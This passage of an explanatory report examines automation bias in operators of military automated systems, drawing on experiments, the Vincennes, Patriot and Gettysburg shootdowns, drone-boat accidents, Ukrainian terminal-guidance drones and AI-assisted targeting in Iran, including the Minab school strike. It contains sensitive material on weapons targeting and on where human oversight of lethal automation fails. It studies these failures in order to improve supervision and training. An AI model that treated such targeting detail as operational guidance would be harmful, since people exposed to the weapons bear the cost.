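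| | Daytime, no circles | Daytime, circles | After midnight, circles | Next morning, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False circles accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct circles rejected | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |

The circles made no measurable difference to how well people told targets from other objects, although Smith and colleagues had expected them to help. They did not clearly save time either. Trained people accepted about a quarter of the false circles and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. Telling them to trust the software less would therefore not solve the problem, because they might accept fewer false circles but would probably reject more correct ones, and a rejected circle could be a missed mine.

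The participants found as many targets after a night without sleep as they had when rested. Nobody did the task at night without circles, so the experiment cannot show whether the software protected them from fatigue. Everyone also did the sessions in the same order, so practice may have made up for tiredness.

Fatigue did affect how well people could judge whether they were right. Participants rated their confidence in each detection, and Smith and colleagues measured how well those ratings separated correct detections from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.75 when participants were rested to 0.70 the next morning. The drop is small, but in real missions such ratings help determine which vehicles or divers are sent to confirm or destroy an object. Participants' trust in the software also declined over the 24 hours, although its behaviour had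 not changed.

Tired participants worked faster. Fatigue may therefore not lower a sailor's fan-out, because a tired sailor may keep up with the boats by spending less time on each decision. A supervisor would find this harder to notice than a drop in fan-out. Participants may also have sped up because they had learned the task or wanted to go home.

The experiment was still easier than real work in one important respect, because each set of images contained ten targets. Smith and colleagues note that real operators often inspect whole data sets without finding a threat, and earlier studies have found that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. For security reasons, the published account omits how often the software was right, so outsiders cannot work out how much trust it deserved.

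### Whether accountability makes people check

If accountability makes operators more careful, it improves control as well as settling who is to blame afterwards. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this idea with students in a simulated flight task. The researchers told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance. They told other groups that they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions, their response time, or how well they kept a marker on target. They told the remaining students that they would not have to account for anything.

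Students who had to account for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this effect. This matters because armed forces often want faster decisions, and the Navy's job standards ask some senior RW sailors to help speed them up. A sailor whose superiors review response times has little reason to stop and query a contact's identification signal.

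Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots in a flight simulator and told some of them that the researchers would hold them accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. In either case, a directive that makes operators responsible may do little for those who do not already feel responsible.

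Another common safeguard is to add a second person. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, compared pairs of students with students working alone. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. The partners may each have relied on the other to check, or both may have relied on the machine. A two-person rule for an armed boat would probably need to give each sailor a separate source of evidence, such as radar for one and the camera for the other.

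Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that designers should consider such problems when they create interfaces for military decision aids. For example, an interface can record which evidence an operator opened before approving a target. A commander could then hold the operator accountable for checking the evidence. This is closer to what worked with the students than holding the operator accountable for the outcome of an attack.

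### Training people on the machine's failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 2008) tested whether planted errors make training more effective. In their experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. Participants could check the computer against the plant's readings. The experimenters warned everyone that the computer might be wrong, but only some participants saw it make mistakes during training.

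Participants who had seen the computer fail during training looked up significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice than those who had only been warned that it could fail. Even they did not check everything, and when the computer gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it. With only 24 people and one wrong diagnosis, the experiment could show that training changed how much people checked, but not that it prevented the most important error, following wrong advice.

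In the pairs experiment, Skitka and colleagues taught some of the students about automation bias, which reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because a trained person can question wrong advice but has no cue to check when the software gives no warning. It is therefore easier to train a sailor with six boats to catch a false "hostile" label than to notice an attacker that the software has failed to flag. For missed attackers, regularly checking the unflagged contacts may help more than a lesson on bias.

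People made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues. This supports the argument that operators need more training as software improves. Instructors need to choose carefully which errors to plant, because obvious ones can make people distrust a useful aid. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which an aid missed targets that people found easy to see. People came to trust and use the aid less, even though it was perfect on the difficult targets. Similarly, a sailor who sees a boat's software mistake an obvious buoy for a warship might then ignore the software at night, when its infrared camera detects far more than the sailor can see.

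Some designers try to slow people down instead of training them. One method requires people to think for a while before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which such methods reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals, and suggest that they might also work for lethal decisions. Their own results suggest that thinking first is not enough by itself, because their participants had already committed to an answer when the robot spoke and most still deferred to it. Answering first probably helps more when people can go back to the evidence.

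People who train with a faulty machine can also learn its faults. In the three experiments described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified images with help from a biased AI went on making its mistakes after the experimenters took it away. In one experiment they made as many errors without the AI as with it. They also extended the bias to ambiguous images. This is a serious problem when the link is lost and the operator or a nearby crew has to manage without the machine. A sailor who has spent a year with software that tends to label small wooden boats as hostile may do the same without it.

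Researchers have also tried to train people and machines as a pair, so that each adapts to the other. Maathuis and Cools cite a simulated search-and-rescue task in which structured exercises improved people's understanding of their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. People may have understood what the robot would do but been unable to respond in time, or had no better plan. The exercises may also have been too short.

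Published experiments on practising for poor communications are scarce, although link loss is the failure that matters most for control. The sonar study did not test it, because participants searched data the vehicles had already collected. A useful test would randomly assign crews to ordinary training or to training with repeated link failures, then cut the link without warning. Researchers should measure how quickly the crews noticed and whether they had set safer limits before launch.

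### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the largest practical tests of one person supervising many machines. Its OFFSET programme sent swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles through mock towns at US Army training sites. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one team's "swarm commander" during the programme's last field exercise. The commander used plans to direct groups of robots instead of steering each one.

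The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions, sometimes in difficult conditions. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots. The trials are good evidence that the old fan-out formulas do not set a hard limit for someone who can command robots in groups. But the commander was an expert from the team that built the system, so the trials don't show what a newly qualified E-4 could do. The swarm also had no lethal decisions for the commander to check, so the trials didn't test whether a commander would notice that one of 100 robots had mistaken a resident for a gunman. The robots' abilities are dated, since the exercise took place in 2021, but the limits on a commander's attention still apply.

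Most watches are quiet. In the experiment reported in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and participants were distracted for almost half the time on average.

Some participants performed well despite being distracted. The best participant paid attention for most of the session, but the second-best did only 1% worse while distracted for almost a third of it, switching attention back to the screen at regular intervals. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. This suggests that sailors might do better with planned breaks and regular checks than with orders to watch a screen for four hours. Applying the finding to an armed boat would be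 risky without further tests. Regular checks work when a vehicle can wait several minutes for help, but a target might appear and the boat might fire between two checks.

### Displays that explain the machine

An operator can check a recommendation more easily if the machine shows the reasons for it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent. For each mission, the agent proposed two plans and ranked them. It was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. The experimenters varied how much the display showed. At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans, and at higher levels they also saw the agent's reasoning and uncertainty.

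Participants made better choices and trusted the agent more as the display revealed more. Their workload and response time did not increase, which makes this the most encouraging result in the older research. The set-up favoured explanations, though, because participants knew something that the agent did not, and a display of its reasoning let them see that this fact had been left out. An explanation is less useful when the error lies in the sensor data. If a boat's software reports that a contact is hostile because it has detected a missile launcher, the sailor still has to work out whether the launcher is really a fishing winch.

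*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by the Washington research centre CSET, draws on aviation to conclude that interfaces contribute to automation bias "even with highly trained users such as pilots". It recommends consistent design, especially for systems likely to be upgraded. An RW sailor who moves between several kinds of boat, each with its own symbols and colours, faces this problem, and classroom training alone cannot fix it.

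### How far the results reach the fleet

Some of these findings have held up with professionals, so automation bias does not affect only undergraduates. Pilots did worse with wrong advice than with none, physicians followed a language model into wrong diagnoses, and Navy specialists accepted false cues in work for which they had trained. The evidence for remedies is much weaker. Most of the favourable results on training, accountability and explanations came from students and other volunteers. Researchers also tried one of these remedies on professional pilots, telling them that they were accountable, and it did not work.

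The machine is also wrong more often in the experiments than it would be on a real watch. In the studies of random robots and aircraft silhouettes, advice was wrong about half the time, and Mercado's agent was wrong in three missions out of eight. No navy would put software that unreliable on an armed boat. Experimenters need frequent errors because a participant who stays for an hour would otherwise see none. But frequent errors may make participants more suspicious than a sailor who has seen the software get 1,000 contacts right in a row, so the experiments could understate how often operators miss errors. Experiments that give no feedback could instead overstate it, because participants have no chance to learn that the advice is poor, as a crew would over several months.

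The sessions were also short. The West Point cadets took a median of 12 minutes, while a sailor may supervise boats for hours and return to the same screen the next day. No one in the experiments was in danger, and a cadet who misidentified an aircraft lost nothing. Fear might make operators check the machine's suggestions more carefully or accept them more readily.

None of the experiments had an enemy who studied the operators and tried to fool them. Experimenters usually introduce errors at random, but an enemy would choose the moment and the kind of error that a crew is least likely to catch. For example, an enemy might let a patrol correctly identify dozens of real fishing boats before sending an armed one that looked the same.

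The Navy's schools could plant errors in the simulator sessions of some RW classes and not others, then test both groups months later with errors neither had seen. The Navy would learn whether the training lasts in the people who will supervise the boats.

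## Accident investigations: crews and automated weapons

Accident investigators see the effects of the fear and noise of combat, which experiments cannot reproduce. They can also compare the machine's records with the crew's memories, sometimes second by second. Three of the four cases here involve air-defence weapons, whose crews have minutes or less to decide. The fourth involves drone boats of the kind that Robotics Warfare Specialists operate.

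### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a routine flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by both airliners and fighters. Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. For the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Navy engineers analysed tapes of the radar data and of button presses by many of the operators. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares these recordings with the crew's testimony, which differs widely from them.

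| | What crew members reported or recalled | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Code 6760, in a mode that both airliners and military aircraft use |
| Altitude just before launch | About 7,800 feet and falling | Almost 13,000 feet and rising |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| Position | Off the usual airliner route | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, about three miles from its centre |

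The misidentification began at one sailor's console. As the airliner took off, he selected it on his screen and queried its identification signal. The query covered an area around the airport and did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions made signals travel unusually far that day, so the console could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew's mistake was partly a design fault, because the console could display one aircraft's reply to an operator who thought he was querying another, even though Aegis had the right data in its main computer.

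After someone announced that the aircraft was an F-14, the crew kept that identification. One officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers acknowledged the remark, but nobody else in the room questioned the identification.

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The sailor who relayed tactical information then began calling out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown a steady climb. He may have read out the range, which was shrinking, and his listeners may have taken it for the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The crew rejected correct data from the machine in favour of what they already believed, so their error was not the automation bias that researchers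 measure in the laboratory.

The crew had about seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. Rogers, the captain, knew of a possible threat for only about four of them, while he was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but rightly waited. The reports he received while waiting were worse than the earlier ones.

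The Navy had given the crew of the Vincennes its highest readiness rating, but the ship had deployed at short notice and missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. In an exercise off the Philippines, the crew had told mock attackers from ordinary air traffic mainly by coded signals that only friendly military aircraft send. This was poor preparation for distinguishing an airliner from an enemy fighter, since neither sends those signals.

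The way Rogers had organised his team also removed a check. He had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a seat near his own, where the officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio. This officer passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the altitude on his own console. A less experienced officer took over as air-warfare coordinator without having finished the formal qualification for the post. In the last minute before launch, he kept pressing the wrong buttons, and Aegis kept prompting him to select a weapon.

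Practice with airliners might have prevented the shootdown, but so might several other changes. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had no Aegis system, yet some of its crew identified the aircraft as a commercial flight. An officer who saw it at about 11,000 feet decided it was no threat to the ship. Unlike the crew that fired, they were not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading towards them. The comparison suggests that stress and the arrangement of the team mattered more than the quality of the equipment.

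Task force orders also required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Experience supported that assumption, because only two of the 150 aircraft that the force's ships had challenged in the previous month were commercial. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even if nobody had called it an F-14. If Crowe was right, avoiding mistakes at the identification console would not have saved the airliner.

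The large screens that senior officers watched could not show altitude, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding it. He also recommended finding a way to make the identification query follow the selected aircraft, holding exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, and studying combat stress. Crowe added that the display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

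Nobody was punished in the end. Fogarty found no negligence, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible because its boats had started the fighting and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, but another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense file contains an order to withdraw the censure, with the name blacked out. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

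### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews in Iraq trusted incorrect data, unlike the Vincennes crew, who had distrusted correct data. Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion, its crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so the operators saw mostly the software's interpretation.

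The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three weaknesses. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars, and some had poor contact even with their own battalion headquarters. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had taught its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow, but in Iraq the crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 allied flights in 30 days.

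Two fatal, wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is roughly one in 20,000, so few trainees would ever see such an error unless instructors planted it. The software's own error rate could have been higher, because crews may have correctly spared other aircraft that it misclassified. Though rare per flight, friendly-fire incidents made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which is consistent with two wrongful shootdowns and nine missile engagements.

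The Board's public summary contains no timeline of either shootdown. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. It also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. They had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

An Army briefing made a similar criticism, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). For 12 years, Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had described the same loss of skill in industrial plants 20 years before, although here both the automation and the Army's choice of exercises caused it.

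In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, argued that the Army still relied too much on crew drills. A drill teaches people to perform a known sequence quickly, but a crew with a doubtful track must first decide whether the sequence applies. More drilling of the same kind could have made the 2003 crews faster without making them better at rejecting a false missile track.

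Better training would probably have helped more here than on Vincennes, because the crews had learned a habit that was wrong for the situation. But even a sceptical crew needs other information to check the software against, and a battery with no reply from the aircraft's identification system and a weak link to headquarters had very little. The Board therefore asked for repairs to the identification system, better information sharing, and more operator control, with changes to software and displays as well as training. Its summary does not mention discipline, and there appears to be no public record of action against the crews.

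### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, launched two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. Vincennes had faced an unfamiliar aircraft from a hostile country, but these jets came from USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier Gettysburg was escorting. One missile hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile narrowly missed.

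The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They had reason to expect such missiles, because the strike group had entered the Red Sea only seven days before and had attacked targets in Yemen a few hours earlier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that Houthi forces replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. One jet's pilot was descending towards the carrier when he saw a missile rise, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). A missile attacking the carrier might also descend towards it, so the flight path could mislead a crew expecting an attack, although an escort's crew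 should also expect the carrier's jets to return.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

In its investigation, published in December 2025, the Navy blamed too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when someone, including a superior, is about to make a mistake. According to a press account carried by Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian website, the captain had lost awareness of the situation and his team could not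 help him regain it.

Inadequate training was clearly part of the cause. The cruiser's crew needed to practise with the carrier, its aircraft and the other ships, which only senior commanders could arrange. More hours at a console would not have replaced that practice. A sailor can learn in a classroom to challenge a captain, but doing so in the few minutes before a launch is much easier in a crew that has rehearsed it. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that action at multiple levels could have prevented it.

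The Navy's short summary does not include what Aegis displayed or whether its software had labelled the jets as missiles, so it is difficult to say how much an improved display would have helped. The summary also lists no specific recommendations, although Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, said that the findings reinforced the need to invest in people.

The Navy says only that it took "appropriate accountability actions", though in the same announcement it reports removing the captain of Harry S. Truman after a collision two months later. On the other outcomes, Washington Examiner quotes an official who felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world". The public cannot tell whether the Navy held the captain, the watch team or more senior commanders to account for the earlier incident.

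### Drone-boat tests off California, 2025

The accidents closest to the RW sailor's job killed no one, and the public knows much less about them. During a US Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Video of the collision shows the stalled boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

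A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when it suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and putting its captain in the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. Both accidents resulted from software failure and human error, according to an anonymous source in a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global. The source said that communication had broken down between onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

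"Human error" here could mean that an operator sent the wrong command, an engineer misconfigured the software, or a test director let one boat keep moving while another was stalled in the water. Training operators would directly address only the first. The reports do not establish what the operators' screens showed, how long they had to react or what training they had received.

Changes to design and procedure look like the more promising remedies. A physical lock on the engine would protect a towing crew whatever the software did, and a test director could order every boat to stop as soon as one stalled. Operators would still need to know when to use these safeguards. The Navy has published no inquiry into either accident, so any recommendations are unknown, and the news reports don't mention anyone being disciplined.

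### Comparing Patriot with Aegis

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) uses Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. The two systems have similar automation, but the Army and Navy built different training and doctrine around them. Patriot crews learned to rely on the system's automatic judgement, while the Navy expected Aegis crews to choose how much to automate and to keep judging for themselves. CSET connects these differences in training and doctrine to different patterns of error, but accepts that mishaps can happen under stress even when an organisation has tried to prevent bias.

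Vincennes fits this account well, because the crew used their own judgement and were wrong. Gettysburg supports it less strongly. The known failures there are human, such as a captain who had lost track of events and a team that did not speak up, but if Aegis had also labelled the jets as missiles, the case would look more like Patriot's. Either way, the Navy's approach did not prevent two serious mistakes on Aegis ships.

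The cases cannot show which service has the better approach. Patriot's two wrongful shootdowns occurred in a single month of very heavy air traffic, while the Aegis cases are 36 years apart. A fair comparison would need the number of times each system's crews faced a doubtful track, and neither service has published that number. The jobs also differ, because a ship's captain has a large staff and several sensors, while a Patriot crew may be almost alone.

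People and machines are good at different parts of the task, so two official conclusions that seem to conflict can both be right. After Iraq, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot. After Vincennes, Fogarty observed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Radar measures altitude far better than a frightened person can remember it, but a person may know that friendly jets are due back when the software lacks that information. In the six-boat patrol, a sailor should therefore be slow to overrule a measured speed or position and much quicker to question the word "hostile".

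A label and a measurement can look equally certain on a screen, although the label is an inference and the measurement comes fairly directly from a sensor. Training can teach sailors the difference, but they will find it easier to apply in a crisis if the screen shows the two separately.

### What the investigations leave out

Investigators study cases where something went wrong and rarely count the times when a crew doubted a false alarm and held fire, so four accidents cannot establish how often trained operators fail. Whether a mistake becomes an accident also depends on luck. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper in the Red Sea, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Ubiratã Online. The error was much like the one on Gettysburg but attracted far less attention.

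Crews can also make the opposite error of waiting too long to fire. An Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark by mistake in 1987, and Fogarty listed the memory of that attack among the influences on Rogers. Studying only wrongful shootdowns would favour making crews slower to fire, because it leaves out the ships they might lose by waiting.

Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning sign look more obvious than it was. They can reduce this problem by asking only what the commander knew at the time, but that standard can excuse a commander whose team had the right answer. Fogarty judged Rogers mainly on what his crew had told him and called his decision prudent. The Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to the captain and called his decision wrong. Rogers might have fared worse under that standard, because consoles around him showed the correct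 altitude.

Memories are unreliable after an event like this. One Vincennes sailor recalled that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The tapes show that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. Without the tapes, his sincere testimony would have supported the false claim that the aircraft was descending before the missiles hit.

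Crews can also pass such errors up the chain of command. The ship's report put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe at first told the public that it had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all of this, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The first accounts of a crew's mistake often come from the crew itself, which is a good reason to wait for recorded data before deciding who was at fault.

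Even the official record is incomplete. The Pentagon blacked out names and some of the rules for using force in the Vincennes report, and it keeps the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot secret. Aegis did not record what Rogers and his two closest advisers did at their consoles, so investigators could not determine which figures they had called up. Investigators also never obtained the airliner's flight recorder, and could only infer that its pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency Vincennes was calling him on. Officers from the armed forces involved in the accidents ran the inquiries, and some of the people who reviewed the findings had approved the policies in question.

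## Observation of war: operators under fire and under time pressure

The wars in Ukraine and Iran have put people who supervise weapons and targeting software under more pressure than any classroom can. Accounts of what they did cover routine practice as well as disasters, so they usefully complement accident reports. But most come from sources with a stake in how the war looks, such as governments reporting their own successes or officials who want to shift blame.

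In both wars, people have chosen a target some time before the weapon hit it, and nobody has carefully checked it again before the strike. For a small attack drone in Ukraine, the gap may be seconds. In the Iranian city of Minab, where American missiles hit a school, the information used to choose the target was years out of date.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, so it turned to cheap uncrewed systems. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report that gives no source for the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the war depends heavily on drone crews, but it does not measure how well those crews choose their targets.

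Both sides jam each other's radio links. A small attack drone is most likely to lose its link near the target, because troops place jammers where they need protection, and because hills and trees block the signal once the drone flies low. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over this last stretch, so that cutting the link no longer saves the target. Designs differ, but an attack with a camera-guided drone typically goes like this:

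| Stage | What happens | What the operator can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The pilot steers by the drone's camera and looks for a target | Everything; the pilot can turn back or crash the drone in an empty field |
| Marking | The pilot puts a frame around a vehicle on the screen, and the software starts tracking it | The attack; the pilot can cancel the mark or move it |
| Handover | The software steers towards the vehicle while the pilot watches | The attack, if the drone accepts an abort command and the link holds |
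| Link loss | The video goes dark, and the software keeps steering | Nothing |
| Impact | The warhead explodes | Nothing; the crew may need a second drone to see what it hit |

A drone flying at an assumed 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres under software control. In that time, a person walking at a normal pace covers about 25 metres, enough to cross a road and reach the marked vehicle. The soldiers inside could also climb out and surrender. If the link has gone, the pilot cannot see or respond to either event.

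The software can also lose the target. It follows the vehicle's appearance in the picture, so smoke or a similar vehicle crossing in front can lead it to track the wrong one. A semi-autonomous drone may then hit a vehicle that nobody selected. A developer can reduce this risk by making the drone dive into open ground when it loses track, instead of looking for another target. A unit that modifies its software near the front and has no time to test it can easily get settings like this wrong.

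An explosive drone boat attacking a warship would go through the same stages. Its software has an easier task on the open sea, where a warship stands out, than in a harbour full of merchant ships.

Terminal guidance shifts importance from steering to the moment when the pilot marks a target. Before putting the frame around a vehicle, the pilot has to judge whether it will still be a proper target when the drone arrives. This judgment is harder to teach during a war. A unit that has lost an experienced pilot needs a replacement quickly, and if a course has to be shorter, practice with software failures is easy to cut because a beginner can reach a target without it.

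Lessons about equipment spread faster than lessons about mistakes. US Army instructors can buy a new type of drone and show it to a class within weeks, but a crew that hits the wrong vehicle has little reason to tell anyone, and may not know of the mistake if it lost its link to the drone.

Hit rates for attack drones need similar caution because they depend on what is counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, of which 50 reach a target area and 30 hit something. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 60% hit rate, while a commander deciding how many drones to order should use 30%. Neither figure shows how many of the 30 hit the target the pilot had marked, or whether the pilot had marked the right one.

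### How fast the United States chose targets in Iran

The Minab strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the United States and Israel's war against Iran. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reported that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. But the American weapons and procedures were very different from those of a drone crew, and much of the human work took place before anyone launched a missile.

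Most of the people doing that work were analysts and planners rather than operators in the strict sense, but like operators, they had to decide whether to accept what software showed them. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the American data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in satellite or drone video and draws a yellow box around each. On one screen, a user can select a target, compare the distance, time and fuel for each aircraft or missile that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

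Maven saves a lot of time by collecting information that people used to gather by hand. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven programme, said staff had once spent 97% of their time assembling data and only 3% analysing it. If staff could spend most of that time on analysis instead, Maven could improve their judgement as well as their speed, but commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets.

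Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude helps the user work with Maven's other parts but does not recommend targets itself, according to Defense One's commentary *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). The New York Times (2026) likewise reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. These accounts are compatible, since Maven could produce such lists without Claude finding the targets.

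American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks, the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Klare reports that the White House claimed more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. These figures are consistent, so the pace is reasonably well established. But the White House published its count to show success, and it includes any targets the military misidentified. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed.

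There appears to be no public count of how many people reviewed these targets. Tech Brew reported that AI had apparently reduced the number of analysts needed from 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to about 20 in Iran. The comparison seems to come from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. That cell dealt with urgent targets that appeared during the fighting, so the result may not apply to a long list of buildings prepared before a war.

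Still, staffing affects how long reviewers can spend on each target. If 20 people had reviewed 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, with one person on each target and no breaks, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. That might be enough to confirm a radar station that appeared in yesterday's photographs, but it is very little time to discover that a naval building has become a school, especially if the evidence is in another database. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it gives in support cover speed and staffing, not errors.

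### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Pentagon has investigated but appears not to have published its findings by early December. Most public information about the strike comes from anonymous officials, satellite images and outside inquiries.

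The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the school was fenced off from the base and had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

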